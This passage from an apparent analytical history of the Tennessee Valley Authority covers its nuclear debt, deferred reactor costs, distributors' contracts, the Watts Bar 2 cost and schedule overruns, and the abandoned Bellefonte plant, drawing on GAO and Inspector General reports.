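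TVA escaped even this belated discipline while it borrowed from the Federal Financing Bank. Private investors later bought its bonds again, but GAO reported in 1995 that Standard & Poor's had rated TVA AAA, its highest grade, without analyzing default risk as it would for an ordinary company. The agency in Washington State had no such protection, so it could not borrow without limit for its last two reactors.

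### What a commission might have done about TVA

In 1995 GAO blamed TVA's financial trouble largely on delays, overruns and shutdowns in its nuclear program, and noted that TVA had escaped the oversight other utilities routinely faced. That oversight would probably have affected some of TVA's decisions more than others. A commission applying the standards of the 1980s would probably have accepted TVA's early reactor orders, as Pennsylvania's investigators accepted those of Duquesne's group. Burns and colleagues found most commissions reluctant to call a company imprudent just for building too much if it had used up-to-date methods to forecast demand.

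TVA would have had more trouble defending its decision to start work on six reactors in 1977 and 1978, when its demand forecasts were already falling. A commission that treated a failure to cancel as a separate decision would have questioned TVA closely about those years. But it might have been as cautious about cancellation as GAO, which was still advising against it in 1980.

Construction at Watts Bar would have been the easiest to challenge, because auditors could have started with the employees' concerns and the replaced cable. If a commission had disallowed the same share of the cost as at Shoreham, it would have disallowed about $2.3 billion of Watts Bar 1's $6.8 billion. This figure is only an indication of scale, because some of the extra cost came from safety rules that applied to all utilities.

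Private owners seem to have stopped building reactors sooner. By 1995 TVA was the only American utility still actively building one, according to GAO. Assets still under construction or deferred made up 47 percent of TVA's investment in plant and equipment, compared with an average of 3 percent at nine neighboring private utilities. The comparison is imperfect because two of the nine, both in Kentucky, had no reactors, but the gap is so large that the neighbors' smaller nuclear programs are unlikely to explain all of it. Private companies had to answer to their commissions and shareholders when they wanted money for a plant, whereas TVA could keep an unfinished reactor on its books for years while deciding what to do.

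A state-style prudence review would not have worked at TVA without other changes, because TVA had no shareholders to absorb disallowed costs. If an outside body had refused to let TVA charge for $2.3 billion of Watts Bar 1, the refusal might have embarrassed TVA's managers, but TVA would have had to cover the money by cutting other spending or charging customers later. If it could do neither, lenders or the federal government would eventually have had to bear the loss.

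For TVA, the more useful check would have been the power to approve reactors before construction and reopen the decision when costs rose or demand fell. But state authorities had seldom used such power to stop a reactor, and Michigan's commission did not have it. A federal body with that power over TVA would have needed to be more willing to stop reactors than most state commissions had been, and to act while forecasts still seemed to justify the plants.

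## 1988–2009: The debt and the costs kept out of rates

Because TVA had no shareholders, its customers would have to pay for its idle reactors, but its board could decide when they started paying. From 1988 until a rate increase in 1998, TVA held its rates steady while its debt rose from about $18 billion to about $27 billion. It kept rates steady partly by cutting costs and partly by leaving billions of dollars of reactor spending out of them.

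### Fewer employees and cheaper loans

TVA cut its workforce from about 34,000 in 1988 to about 16,500 in 1995. The cuts began under Marvin Runyon, who became chairman in 1988, and continued under Craven Crowell, who was chairman by 1995. TVA told GAO that the smaller payroll saved about $400 million a year. Fewer power plant breakdowns saved another $100 million on fuel and purchased power, and cheaper loans saved $300 million. Together these savings equaled about 15 percent of TVA's 1994 revenue.

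Between 1980 and 1984 TVA borrowed heavily from the Federal Financing Bank at 10.4 to 14.9 percent. Interest rates later fell, but TVA had no right to repay most of its loans from the bank early. It therefore sold new bonds at lower rates, bought Treasury securities with the proceeds and put them in a trust from which it could not withdraw them. The trust paid off the old loans as they came due, and TVA's accounts showed only the new bonds, an arrangement accountants call in-substance defeasance. The Treasury securities also paid the new, lower rates, so TVA had to buy enough of them to cover the old loans' higher interest, which reduced the saving.

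TVA did not count the old debt covered by these trusts toward its $30 billion debt ceiling. That debt came to $3.8 billion in September 1994, and including it would have raised the total counted toward the ceiling from $25.5 billion to $29.3 billion. Leaving it out was reasonable because the trusts held enough safe assets to pay it.

Starting in 1989, TVA refinanced a total of about $20 billion in debt and cut its average interest rate from 10.1 to 7.3 percent. At the old rate, $18 billion of debt would cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest, while at the new rate $26 billion would cost about $1.9 billion. TVA could therefore borrow another $8 billion with hardly any increase in its yearly interest bill. It could not count on doing so again. About $8.4 billion of its debt would mature by 1998, and if TVA had to refinance that debt at higher rates, each extra percentage point would add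 $84 million a year to its interest bill.

### How TVA kept the principal off customers' bills

The law required TVA's rates to cover depreciation, but a power plant begins to depreciate only when it enters service. Until then, TVA recorded what it had spent as construction in progress, and customers did not pay for it. TVA also added much of the interest on its loans to the recorded cost of the reactors, so customers did not pay that interest at the time either. By 1994 TVA had $14 billion invested in five reactors that produced no power, and over $5 billion of that was interest.

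In 1990 TVA stopped adding interest to the cost of Watts Bar 1 and Bellefonte and began charging customers for the interest as it came due. GAO estimated that interest on the idle reactors came to $833 million in 1994, or about 15 percent of TVA's revenue. The reactors' $14 billion cost stayed off customers' bills. TVA would start charging for a reactor only when it finished or cancelled it. It could depreciate a finished reactor over 40 years, or write off a cancelled one over a period the board chose. If TVA did neither, it could put off the charge indefinitely.

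Suppose TVA borrows $1 billion at 7 percent for a reactor and then stops work. The table compares two choices. TVA can charge customers for the reactor in equal parts over 30 years and use the money to repay the loan, or it can leave the reactor on the books.

| | Charged over 30 years | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| First year's cost to customers | $103 million | $70 million |
| Paid after ten years | $928 million | $700 million |
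| Still owed after ten years | $667 million | $1 billion |

Deferral lowers the first year's bill by about a third. But after ten years, customers have paid $700 million for a reactor that has produced no electricity, and they still owe the whole $1 billion.

TVA had spent $6.2 billion on three unfinished reactors, Watts Bar 2 and the two Bellefonte units, but had done no significant work on them for nearly seven years. Finishing them could cost another $8.8 billion. In December 1994 TVA announced that it would not complete them by itself, but it did not cancel them. It was considering working with another company, converting them to natural gas or waiting longer. Waiting added nothing to that year's rates. Cancelling them would have added $207 million a year to customers' costs if TVA spread the charge over 30 years, or $620 million a year over ten years, the period it had used for its eight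 cancelled reactors.

GAO estimated what customers would pay once TVA began charging for all five idle reactors, including about $900 million that TVA still had to spend on two of them.

| Reactors | Cost to recover | Period | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar 2, Bellefonte 1 and 2 | $6.2 billion | 30 years | $207 million |
| Watts Bar 1 | $6.8 billion | 40 years | $170 million |
| Browns Ferry 3 | $1.7 billion | 22 years | $77 million |
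| Total | $14.7 billion | | $454 million |

The total was about 9 percent of the revenue TVA needed in 1994, so rates would have to rise by about that much unless TVA found savings elsewhere. If TVA wrote off the three mothballed reactors over 15 years, the increase would be $660 million, or 12 percent. Neither figure includes interest, most of which customers were already paying.

GAO noted that TVA's auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, approved TVA's 1994 accounts but added a "matter of emphasis" about the $6.2 billion. GAO went further and argued that accounting rules required TVA to start charging for the three reactors immediately, because they were no longer real construction projects. TVA maintained that doing so would break the same rules.

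### TVA's finances in 1994

GAO compared TVA with nine neighboring private utilities. Financing costs took 35 percent of TVA's revenue, while the neighbors averaged 16 percent, including dividends to shareholders. If only payments that a company could not skip in a bad year are counted, the neighbors' average falls to 8 percent, but TVA's figure stays at 35 percent because all of its financing costs were interest.

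The closest match in size was American Electric Power, which served areas north of TVA.

| 1994 | TVA | American Electric Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 25,913 MW | 23,670 MW |
| Revenue | $5.4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Debt | $26.1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Net financing costs, including dividends | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Assets not yet charged to customers | $15.7 billion | $0.3 billion |

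TVA's figure for uncharged assets includes nearly $2 billion of projects other than reactors. The comparison slightly favors the private companies, because GAO counted only the dividends they paid out and not the profits they kept, which also belong to shareholders. But TVA had advantages too, including cheaper fuel and no federal income tax, and it still spent twice as much on financing per dollar of revenue.

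Nuclear plants made up 69 percent of the net value of TVA's plant and equipment but produced only 14 percent of its electricity. Coal plants and dams made up 19 percent of the value and produced almost 86 percent of the electricity. Some of this contrast arose because TVA had built most of its dams and coal plants at much lower prices and had already depreciated much of their cost. But by 1994 it had depreciated only 7 percent of its remaining nuclear investment, leaving later customers to pay the other 93 percent.

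In 1994 TVA spent $2 billion on plant and equipment but had only $1.1 billion left from its operations to pay for it, so its debt grew by about $900 million. GAO calculated that TVA would have to cut its debt in half, by about $13 billion, to bring its financing costs down to those of neighboring utilities. A 10 percent rate increase would repay only about $5 billion over ten years, even if no customers left or used less electricity because of it.

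### What bond buyers checked

Investors who bought TVA's bonds had little reason to ask whether TVA was spending their money well, because they expected Washington to step in if it could not pay. In May 1995, when TVA was selling new bonds, Standard & Poor's, one of the two main rating agencies, wrote that its AAA rating "does not reflect TVA's underlying business or financial condition." Moody's, the other, thought TVA would be highly unlikely to keep its top rating without its federal status.

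The rating agencies had seen many of the same problems as GAO. Standard & Poor's mentioned TVA's heavy fixed costs, its unfinished nuclear work and the high cost of producing additional power. An ordinary company with those problems would probably have had to pay more to borrow, and its managers might have dropped a reactor to save the interest. TVA paid almost nothing extra, so its lenders' knowledge of the problems had little effect on its choices.

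It was sensible to expect a rescue, because Congress would have had strong reasons to prevent a default by TVA. Pension funds, mutual funds and insurers held many securities of this kind. A default might also have frightened investors who had lent about $1.5 trillion to other companies Congress had set up, such as the mortgage lender Fannie Mae.

### Why distributors stayed

TVA told GAO that the marketplace was the toughest overseer. Markets discipline a utility mainly through customers who can buy power elsewhere, which TVA's distributors could hardly do.

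Until the late 1980s, distributors signed 20-year contracts that they could cancel after six years by giving four years' notice. In 1989, after Memphis began looking for other suppliers, TVA rewrote its contracts to require ten years' notice. The new contracts renewed automatically every year, so the earliest exit was always ten years away. They also required distributors to buy all their power from TVA. A distributor that left early would owe a minimum payment based on its contracted capacity. TVA officials said that no distributor had ever broken a contract.

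In 1992 Congress let FERC order a utility to carry a competitor's electricity over its lines, which gave wholesale customers outside TVA's territory a way to shop for power. Congress exempted TVA from carrying power for use inside its own territory, except in Bristol, Virginia. Most distributors could therefore complete their ten years' notice and still have no line to bring in another company's power.

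Memphis had the most bargaining power because it bought more than 10 percent of TVA's electricity. In the late 1980s the city's utility forecast that TVA's wholesale price, adjusted for inflation, would fall from 4.3 to 4.0 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2010 if all went well, but would almost double to 8.2 cents if the nuclear program kept running into delays and overruns. The city decided to stay with TVA after winning concessions, including a credit for running its own transmission lines.

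Bristol was much smaller but had an older contract that still allowed four years' notice. In May 1990 it told TVA it would leave in June 1995. TVA offered to extend the old terms through 1997 and to charge the city's factories less, and Bristol accepted. Several of those factories were soon saving more than $80,000 a month. Bristol still planned to invite bids from other suppliers for 1997.

The Four County Electric Power Association, a cooperative near Columbus, Mississippi, gave notice in December 1993 that it would leave TVA. Its chief executive had read TVA's financial statements and decided that TVA's nuclear costs were "uncompetitive." Four County asked for bids to supply 175 megawatts and received 22 proposals totaling 2,000 megawatts. It expected to save about 25 percent by switching. But its contract with TVA ran until 2003, and it would probably have to pay for new power lines to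 reach another supplier.

These cases suggest that TVA responded to customers who could plausibly leave. But a discount for Memphis or Bristol left other customers to repay the debt. TVA also had a financial reason to make it hard to leave, because each departure would mean fewer customers to cover its fixed costs.

Some of the utilities that might have supplied TVA's distributors were weaker competitors than they seemed. Kentucky Utilities had the lowest rates of TVA's private neighbors but could serve only small distributors, and transmission would have added about 10 percent to the price of Virginia Power's electricity. American Electric Power was a more serious rival. It had about 5,000 megawatts more capacity than it had ever needed at one time, and it wanted to sell to TVA's largest distributors.

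### TVA's reply

In June 1995 TVA sent GAO a long letter disputing its draft. By then Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already announced GAO's main figures in a June 7 press release, *TVA’S FINANCES IN NUCLEAR MELTDOWN* (1995), and complained that Crowell still wanted to finish Watts Bar 1 and restart Browns Ferry 3.

TVA described itself as a healthy corporation that could easily pay its debts. It argued that comparing it with private utilities was unfair because it could not sell shares and so had to borrow, but GAO had allowed for this by including dividends in the private companies' costs. TVA also objected to treating construction projects as a $14 billion burden. This objection was good for Watts Bar 1 and Browns Ferry 3, which accounted for nearly $8 billion of the total and were close to producing power, but much weaker for the three reactors on which work had stopped years earlier.

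TVA was too optimistic about what the two reactors would earn. It expected them to bring in $626 million a year, enough to cover their cost without a rate increase. GAO pointed out that TVA could sell all of the reactors' output at current prices only if demand rose by more than 10 percent by the time they started. TVA itself forecast growth of 2.4 percent a year, which would bring in only about $130 million in the first year. TVA would have to use the rest of the electricity to replace power from its existing plants or sell it cheaply to other utilities.

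TVA also relied on *The Ties That Bind*, a study it had commissioned from the consultants Palmer Bellevue. The study concluded in April 1995 that TVA produced power cheaply and was financially strong enough to compete. But it left out interest and depreciation, which together came to nearly half of the revenue TVA needed in 1994. A utility that charged only its running costs could not repay its loans. Palmer Bellevue was a division of Coopers & Lybrand, which audited TVA's accounts while also advising it on how to present its case to Congress.

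The consultants recommended removing the fence around TVA's territory in two stages. TVA would first gain the right to sell power to utilities outside the fence while competitors remained shut out, an arrangement GAO called a "one-way fence." TVA's own distributors would later be free to choose their supplier.

Crowell gave Congress a gloomier view when he testified about selling TVA to private owners. He said buyers would "take the cream and leave the skim to the taxpayers," and he believed the nuclear program would end in a bailout. He was arguing against a sale, so he had reason to make it sound unattractive, but his warning is hard to reconcile with TVA's claim that its debt put no taxpayers at risk.

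TVA suggested that private utilities had influenced GAO. GAO answered that it had also consulted distributors, public power groups and rating agencies. Two outside reviewers agreed with GAO's conclusions, but both had earlier served on the committee behind the 1987 Southern States Energy Board study that called for a new kind of TVA board.

### The plan to halve the debt

In July 1997 TVA accepted much of GAO's diagnosis and published a ten-year plan to cut its debt from $27.4 billion to about $13.2 billion by 2007, when many distributors' contracts could begin to expire. TVA planned to raise rates in 1998 to bring in about $325 million more a year, hold spending on plant and equipment to about $600 million a year, and meet most growth in demand by buying power from other utilities.

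TVA also planned to charge customers for most of its deferred assets, which had fallen to $8.5 billion after Watts Bar 1 and Browns Ferry 3 entered service. The plan would leave $500 million in 2007, TVA's estimate of what its three unfinished reactors would then be worth. TVA had spent $6.3 billion on those reactors, so it was privately assuming that over 90 percent of the money was lost, although in 1995 it had still defended classifying them as construction in progress.

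In April 1999 GAO judged that the plan addressed the right problems but left out some large costs. TVA now intended to build some new generating capacity as well as buy power. It also faced new environmental rules, and Congress was expected to stop paying for most of its flood control and other non-power work. TVA put the extra cost at about $1 billion and expected to reach its debt goal two years late, in 2009.

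By early 2001 TVA had given up its original debt target for 2007 and set a new one of $19.6 billion. It had reduced its debt by about $1.4 billion in three years, half of what it had planned, because revenue was lower and spending higher than expected. GAO estimated that the higher debt would add $416 million in interest in 2008. Fixed financing costs still took 28 cents of every dollar of TVA's revenue in 1999, compared with about 9 cents at its likely competitors.

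TVA did somewhat better at first with its deferred assets. It charged customers for $1.1 billion of them in three years, as planned, though it also added about $600 million of new ones. But it still carried the three unfinished reactors on its books at $6.3 billion, so it had evidently charged customers for its other deferred costs first. It now expected to have $3.9 billion of deferred assets left in 2007 instead of $500 million.

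In August 2006, GAO put TVA's debt at about $23.1 billion. TVA had reduced it by $4.3 billion in nine years, about 30 percent of the reduction it had promised to make in ten. The plan still did some good, because TVA had stopped adding to its debt and its yearly interest had fallen from about $2.0 billion in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 2000.

### Leases and prepayments outside the ceiling

The $23.1 billion figure also left out some of what TVA owed. Congress's ceiling covered bonds and notes, but TVA also raised money through lease-leasebacks and energy prepayments. In a lease-leaseback, an owner leases its equipment to investors for a large upfront payment, then rents it back for many years. In an energy prepayment, a customer pays in advance, usually at a discount, for electricity that the utility will deliver later. In both cases, TVA received cash immediately and took on a future obligation,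 much as if it had borrowed.

TVA was about $7 billion below its legal debt ceiling in 2006, so it did not need the leases and prepayments to stay within the law. They did make its progress in reducing debt harder to judge, because a utility that repays a bond with money from a lease reports less debt but may owe just as much. TVA eventually corrected this itself by setting a goal of reducing its "total financing obligations" by $7.1 billion between 2004 and 2015, with $6.7 billion of the reduction in ordinary debt and $0.4 billion in leases and prepayments. GAO found TVA's approach reasonable, and TVA accepted both of GAO's suggestions for improving its forecasts.

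### Why TVA did not default

TVA kept paying its bondholders throughout this period. GAO's *Financial Management* (1997) put the net cost of federal electricity programs at about $8.6 billion over five years but called TVA's share minimal. In that sense, TVA was right that it could carry its debt, and GAO now looks too pessimistic for having questioned TVA's "long-term viability" in 1995.

GAO's *Federal Electricity Activities*, published in September 1997, called the risk that the federal government would lose money on TVA "remote" under existing law but "reasonably possible" if TVA lost its protection from competitors. In 1999 the Clinton administration proposed ending that protection after January 1, 2003, and TVA supported the idea. But the protection was still in force in 2006, after California's sharp price increases of 2000 and 2001 had shown that opening electricity markets could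 go badly. TVA therefore never had to prove that it was ready to compete, as it claimed.

The laws and contracts that kept distributors from leaving also protected taxpayers, because TVA could rely on its customers to pay for the idle reactors. TVA raised rates again in October 2005 and was preparing a clause that would adjust them automatically when fuel prices changed. In planning to reduce its debt through 2015, TVA assumed that it would add no power plants except by restarting Browns Ferry 1. GAO warned that any other plant would use up money meant for repaying debt, and TVA was already forecasting that it would need more generating capacity by 2015.

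## 2002–2021: Browns Ferry 1, Watts Bar 2 and the attempts to revive Bellefonte

TVA's plans for reducing its debt allowed for one addition to its power plants, Browns Ferry 1, which had stood idle since 1985. In August 2007, three months after that reactor restarted, TVA's board voted to finish Watts Bar 2. TVA was soon trying to revive Bellefonte too. It had abandoned or suspended all three projects in the 1980s, and its second attempts at them had very different results.

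| | Browns Ferry 1 | Watts Bar 2 | Bellefonte 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $1.8 billion to restart (2002) | $2.49 billion to finish (2007) | $650 million to build (1970s) |
| Cost | About $1.8 billion | About $4.7 billion | $5 billion to $6 billion, never finished |
| Planned start | 2007 | 2012 | 1977 and 1978 |
| Outcome | Restarted in 2007 | In service in 2016 | Permits expired in 2021 |

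The first two columns leave out what TVA had spent before it stopped. At Watts Bar 2 this was $1.8 billion, according to *TVA Resets Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Work After Cost, Schedule Overruns*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR.

### Browns Ferry 1

TVA's board approved the restart of Browns Ferry 1 in May 2002, when it still had three full-time directors. It expected the work to take five years, and the reactor started in May 2007, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Project Set-Up and Management Issues* (2012). Most accounts put the final cost close to the estimate, at roughly $1,600 per kilowatt for about 1,150 megawatts. This was far less than the $5,800 per kilowatt TVA had spent on Watts Bar 1.

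TVA had some large advantages in restarting Browns Ferry 1. The reactor had already run commercially, and TVA had gained experience by restarting two others of the same model in the same building. Those restarts had been expensive, especially at Browns Ferry 3. For Unit 1, TVA hired separate companies for design and construction, bought the equipment itself, and kept the other two reactors running during the work.

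### The 2007 estimate for Watts Bar 2

Watts Bar 2 had never run, and nobody knew exactly what was in it. In 2005 TVA estimated that finishing it would cost $2.182 billion, but it got this figure by adjusting a 1994 study for inflation. In December 2006 it hired the engineering firm Bechtel to spend six months preparing a proper estimate.

Such an estimate depends on walkdowns, in which engineers go through the plant and record what is installed and what is missing. Some of TVA's nuclear staff told the Inspector General's office that the project's site vice president halted the study in May 2007, before the walkdowns were complete, because he thought he had enough to show the board. He had come from the restart of Browns Ferry 1. The study also used labor rates from the Browns Ferry restart, although the work at Watts Bar 2 was more complex.

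Bechtel offered three schedules, of 48, 54 and 60 months, costing between $2.35 billion and $2.49 billion. The board unanimously chose the 60-month schedule. Before the end of the month, TVA's managers had added a 54-month alternative, which became their working target.

The estimate included only about 6 percent for surprises, or roughly $150 million. The eventual overrun was about 15 times as large.

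To save time, TVA let construction begin before the designers were far enough ahead. Without finished designs, planners could not write complete work orders, which tell crews what to install and where. The planners fell behind and issued incomplete instructions, so crews stood waiting for engineers to explain them. In 2011 TVA checked a sample of the planned work orders and found that crews could carry out only 10 percent of them. Late designs also delayed parts, and in December 2010, more than three years into the project, 1,088 valves had not arrived.

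### An owner that would not let its contractor manage

In October 2007 TVA gave Bechtel a $1 billion contract to design the remaining work, buy the materials and build the plant. In the 1970s, by contrast, TVA was its own builder and had no contractor to hold to account. About 15 TVA employees were supposed to oversee Bechtel.

But TVA's site vice president made "virtually every decision," according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General, down to reading job applicants' résumés. A consultant said they had never seen one person have so much control over a project that size. By early 2011, nearly 3,500 people were working on the project. The 15 employees were too few to manage that work or judge it properly, and they stopped judging it when they tried to manage it.

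When TVA complained about Bechtel's staff in December 2010, Bechtel replied that TVA had approved nearly all of them. Staffing agencies had supplied 52 percent of the construction team, and about half of those workers were TVA retirees or other former employees. Bechtel said TVA's site managers had influenced their hiring. TVA's complaint also had some merit, because Bechtel had never signed up the two large engineering firms it had promised as partners, and it went through five project directors in just over four years.

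TVA could not easily dismiss Bechtel. The plant had to meet an engineering code that required a certified builder, and only Bechtel held the certificate for this project. Bechtel did not get it until December 2009, more than a year late, and a replacement would have had to start again. TVA did move about a quarter of Bechtel's work to another company in September 2009.

### How a late project stayed on schedule

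Until June 2011, managers reported that Watts Bar 2 was on time and on budget. They could do this because they kept replacing the schedule.

| Schedule issued | Work behind schedule | What a weekly status report said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 1.29 million hours by September 2009 | — |
| October 2009 | 286,000 hours by October 2010 | On schedule to finish in 54 months |
| November 2010 | 273,000 hours by February 2011 | Three months behind the 54-month target, so three months ahead of the board's |

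Each new schedule moved the unfinished work later but kept almost the same finishing date, so the project needed more workers to do more work in less time. Bechtel had first expected to need 1,600 to 1,800 craft workers at the peak. TVA thought this was too many, and the figure came down to 1,200. By the October 2009 schedule it was almost 2,500. The new charts left out the earlier shortfalls, so a director who saw only the latest chart would have seen a project that seemed to be on track.

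Payments to Bechtel also gave a false impression of progress. TVA paid the company extra for reaching yearly milestones, and Bechtel reached 35 of 38 in the first two years while falling more than a million hours behind. Over three years it earned more than $8.5 million in these fees. TVA's nuclear construction staff received part of their bonuses for the same milestones, so both sides had a reason to choose easy ones.

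In February 2010 an internal TVA team concluded that the project was three to five months behind its 54-month schedule and that TVA's managers were too involved in running it to oversee it. The senior vice president for nuclear construction told the team that this was not the way to perform oversight and ordered a different kind of review. He responded in much the same way to a second report in March, allowing only the part about pipe hangers to go forward and having it addressed to Bechtel. Some of the people who wrote these assessments believed that doing so had hurt their careers.

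That August he hired outside consultants to assess the project's risks. One of them said the site vice president more or less told the team to get off the site. They ended up examining only some of the plant's systems, using old data.

The Inspector General's staff had attended project meetings since October 2007, but managers there described every difficulty as normal or recoverable. In February 2011 the office asked the senior vice president for all internal assessments, including drafts. He did not supply the two critical ones from 2010 and later called this an "oversight."

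The two managers closest to the project had left their posts by the end of 2011. The office concluded that their "hide-the-ball" approach had discouraged others from speaking up, delayed the discovery of problems and made them much more expensive. It could not establish how far up TVA the warnings had gone, so it is unclear how much the chief executive and the board knew.

The Inspector General's office also cited an NRC report to Congress on why nuclear projects went wrong. The causes included owners' inability to control their contractors, inexperience, and a false sense of security after earlier successes. The office dated the report to 2007, but the NRC had published it in 1984, when Watts Bar 2 was first under construction.

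### The reset of 2012

On April 5, 2012, TVA announced that Watts Bar 2 would cost between $4 billion and $4.5 billion and would not be ready until late 2015. "We were too aggressive in terms of time and cost," its chief executive, Tom Kilgore, told reporters, according to ENR. TVA blamed its leaders' failure to test the targets, the use of Browns Ferry labor rates, poor work orders and the lack of simple measures that would have exposed the problems. It attributed $800 million of an expected $1.7 billion overrun to errors in the original estimate.

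Utility Dive reported that TVA accepted its Inspector General's main findings, but Bechtel did not. Bechtel argued that its 2007 study had followed what everyone then considered reasonable practice, and that it had warned TVA about the number of workers needed. The Inspector General's office agreed that Bechtel had given this warning, but noted that it was in an 80-page document and that a joint management report soon afterward still described the schedule as achievable.

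Mike Skaggs, who had begun reviewing the project in October 2011, said TVA now had a "high-confidence" estimate, according to Power Magazine. TVA had better reasons to be confident this time because workers had completed more than 2,000 walkdowns and the estimate gave a range of costs instead of a single figure.

The estimate was still too low. In January 2016 the board met privately and approved another $200 million, WPLN reported. Kilgore's successor, Bill Johnson, blamed unforeseen costs such as new safety requirements after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which TVA had also cited when it raised the budget in 2012. Adding $200 million to the top of the 2012 range gives $4.7 billion, the figure usually given for the final cost. The reactor entered service later in 2016, 43 years after TVA began building it and four years later than planned in 2007.

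The overrun mattered to customers but did not necessarily make the reactor a bad purchase. If TVA recovers the money over 40 years at 3 percent interest above inflation, and the reactor runs as well as TVA's others did from 2006 to 2010, the original $2.49 billion would have added about 1.2 cents to each kilowatt-hour. At $4.7 billion, it adds about 2.3 cents. Fuel and running costs of a little under 2 cents bring the total to a bit more than 4 cents, excluding the $1.8 billion spent before 1985.

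Stopping in 2012 would have been hard to justify, because the plant was 70 percent finished. If TVA had already spent the whole original budget, finishing the plant would have cost the extra $1.5 billion to $2 billion, or $1,300 to $1,700 per kilowatt, about what Browns Ferry 1 had cost. The board needed an accurate cost estimate in 2007, when it could still have compared Watts Bar 2 with other ways of getting the power.

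Some smaller failures came to light later. The Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Inspector general finds 4-year parts audit lapse* reported that TVA had gone four years without auditing the commercial-grade parts it was buying for the reactor. Thousands of them lacked the paperwork needed to show that they were fit for nuclear use, and the NRC cited TVA for it. A separate audit, the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Watts Bar Nuclear Unit 2 Quality Assurance Program*, found that the quality assurance staff had generally been effective. The office also found that Bechtel had overbilled TVA by $6.8 million between 2010 and 2015, which Bechtel disputed, according to Utility Dive.

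### Fear of speaking up, thirty years later

TVA was finishing Watts Bar 2 at the same site where employees had raised more than 5,000 concerns in the 1980s. In 2012 the Inspector General's office advised TVA to find out whether the departed managers had damaged the culture there. TVA agreed to use confidential surveys and an employee advisory group. The office thought this was not quite enough and urged TVA to ask contractors' workers as well.

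In its March 2016 letter, the NRC warned that some Watts Bar operations employees might not feel free to raise safety concerns. These employees ran the plant, whereas the people whom managers had silenced in 2010 were assessing the construction schedule, so the letter does not prove that TVA ignored its Inspector General's advice. But employees at Watts Bar had again found it risky to give their superiors bad news, despite a new board, new managers and an independent Inspector General.

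The NRC heard about the problem much sooner than it had in the 1980s. It sent its letter the year after the reactor start-up that led to some of its later penalties. It also went further in 2020, when it fined TVA and cited individuals. In 1988 the commissioners had rejected a much smaller fine over TVA's statements about Watts Bar.

The NRC was slow to finish the case, however, and the fine was tiny for a utility of TVA's size. Watts Bar 2 entered service in 2016 despite the letter. Unresolved concerns in 1985 had delayed Watts Bar 1's license by a decade, although the NRC then had evidence of widespread construction defects, which gave it a stronger reason to refuse.

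### Bellefonte from 1974 to 2011

TVA received construction permits for Bellefonte, in northeastern Alabama, in December 1974. The plant's two reactors were the last ordered from Babcock & Wilcox, according to Bradford. The company had also designed the reactor that partly melted at Three Mile Island, so Bellefonte received special scrutiny after 1979.

When TVA stopped work at Bellefonte in 1988, it considered unit 1 about 88 percent complete and unit 2 about 58 percent. Bradford and the American Nuclear Society both write that construction resumed in 1993, but little can have been done, because GAO reported in 1995 that TVA had done no significant work there for nearly seven years. In 2001 TVA still expected to finish both reactors, one in 2011 and the other in 2014.

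TVA cancelled the two Bellefonte units in 2005, and the NRC ended their permits in September 2006. TVA sold steam generators, large pumps, condenser tubes and other equipment or moved them to its other plants. Its estimates of how much was complete fell to 55 percent for unit 1 and 35 percent for unit 2, which left Bellefonte less complete 32 years into the project than it had been after 14 years.

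TVA was meanwhile planning two new reactors on the same site. A group of utilities and manufacturers called NuStart wanted to build the first of a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000. A federal program would pay half of the engineering and license application costs. TVA applied for the license on October 30, 2007, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bellefonte Nuclear Plant Combined License Application Withdrawn By Tennessee Valley Authority*. But the project fell behind a similar one at Vogtle in Georgia, and NuStart moved its support there. TVA dropped the new reactors in 2011 and withdrew the application in 2016.

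In 2008, less than a year after applying to build the new reactors, TVA asked the NRC to reinstate its permits for the old ones. The NRC agreed in February 2009. An environmental group sued the NRC, and a federal appeals court decided the case three years later (InforMEA's *Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, Petitioner v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012)). TVA kept the permits, so the challenge evidently failed.

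TVA now planned to finish the old reactors in 2017 and 2021. It gave up unit 2 again in 2009, when electricity sales were falling and it had a huge coal ash spill to clean up. In August 2010 the board authorized $248 million for unit 1, and a year later it voted to finish the reactor.

In that vote, the board made full construction at Bellefonte conditional on progress at Watts Bar 2, in keeping with TVA's rule of building one nuclear project at a time. When Watts Bar 2 slipped by three years, Bellefonte had to wait. The delay gave TVA time to review its estimate for Bellefonte and to see that demand was not growing as expected. In June 2013 TVA cut the staff there from 540 to about 140. By 2015 its long-term plan showed no need for another large plant of this kind for at least 20 years.

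### The sale that failed

The board declared Bellefonte surplus in May 2016. An appraiser had valued the site at $36 million, and Bradford calculated that TVA's customers would get back less than a penny for each dollar they had spent there.

TVA did better than that at the auction in November. Nuclear Development, a company owned by the real estate developer Franklin Haney, bid $111 million and planned to invest up to $13 billion to complete the reactors, according to ENR's *DC Developer Wins TVA Auction To Complete Alabama Nuke Site*. In 2013, Haney and a former TVA chairman, Dennis Bottorff, had drafted a proposal to finish the plant with private money and federal tax credits.

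Nuclear Development had two years to close the purchase. It needed the NRC to approve the transfer of the construction permits but did not apply until November 2018, the month the sale was due to close. TVA concluded "hours before closing" that going ahead would be illegal, a judge later wrote in *Nuclear Development, LLC v. TN Valley Authority* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2021). Haney's company sued to make TVA sell.

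Judge Liles Burke ruled for TVA on August 26, 2021. He blamed the missing approval entirely on the company's "slow decision-making and casual approach" (ENR, *TVA Ends Key Link to Long-Unfinished Alabama Nuclear Plant*). But he ordered TVA to pay the company $22.9 million plus interest (Chattanooga Times Free Press, *Judge rules TVA didn't breach contract over Bellefonte*). Nuclear Engineering International described the payment as a refund. Further rulings in the summer of 2022 confirmed the judgment (Logan 2022, *Judge rules in favor of TVA over Bellefonte sale*).

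TVA let Bellefonte's construction permits expire on October 1, 2021. The American Nuclear Society's *TVA gives up construction permits for Bellefonte units* puts TVA's spending on the two reactors at more than $5 billion, while Bradford gives $6 billion. The lower figure fits GAO's accounts better. In 1997 TVA had $6.3 billion invested in its three unfinished reactors. If $1.8 billion of that was for Watts Bar 2, about $4.5 billion was for Bellefonte, and the later attempts to revive it could have brought the total to a little over $5 billion.

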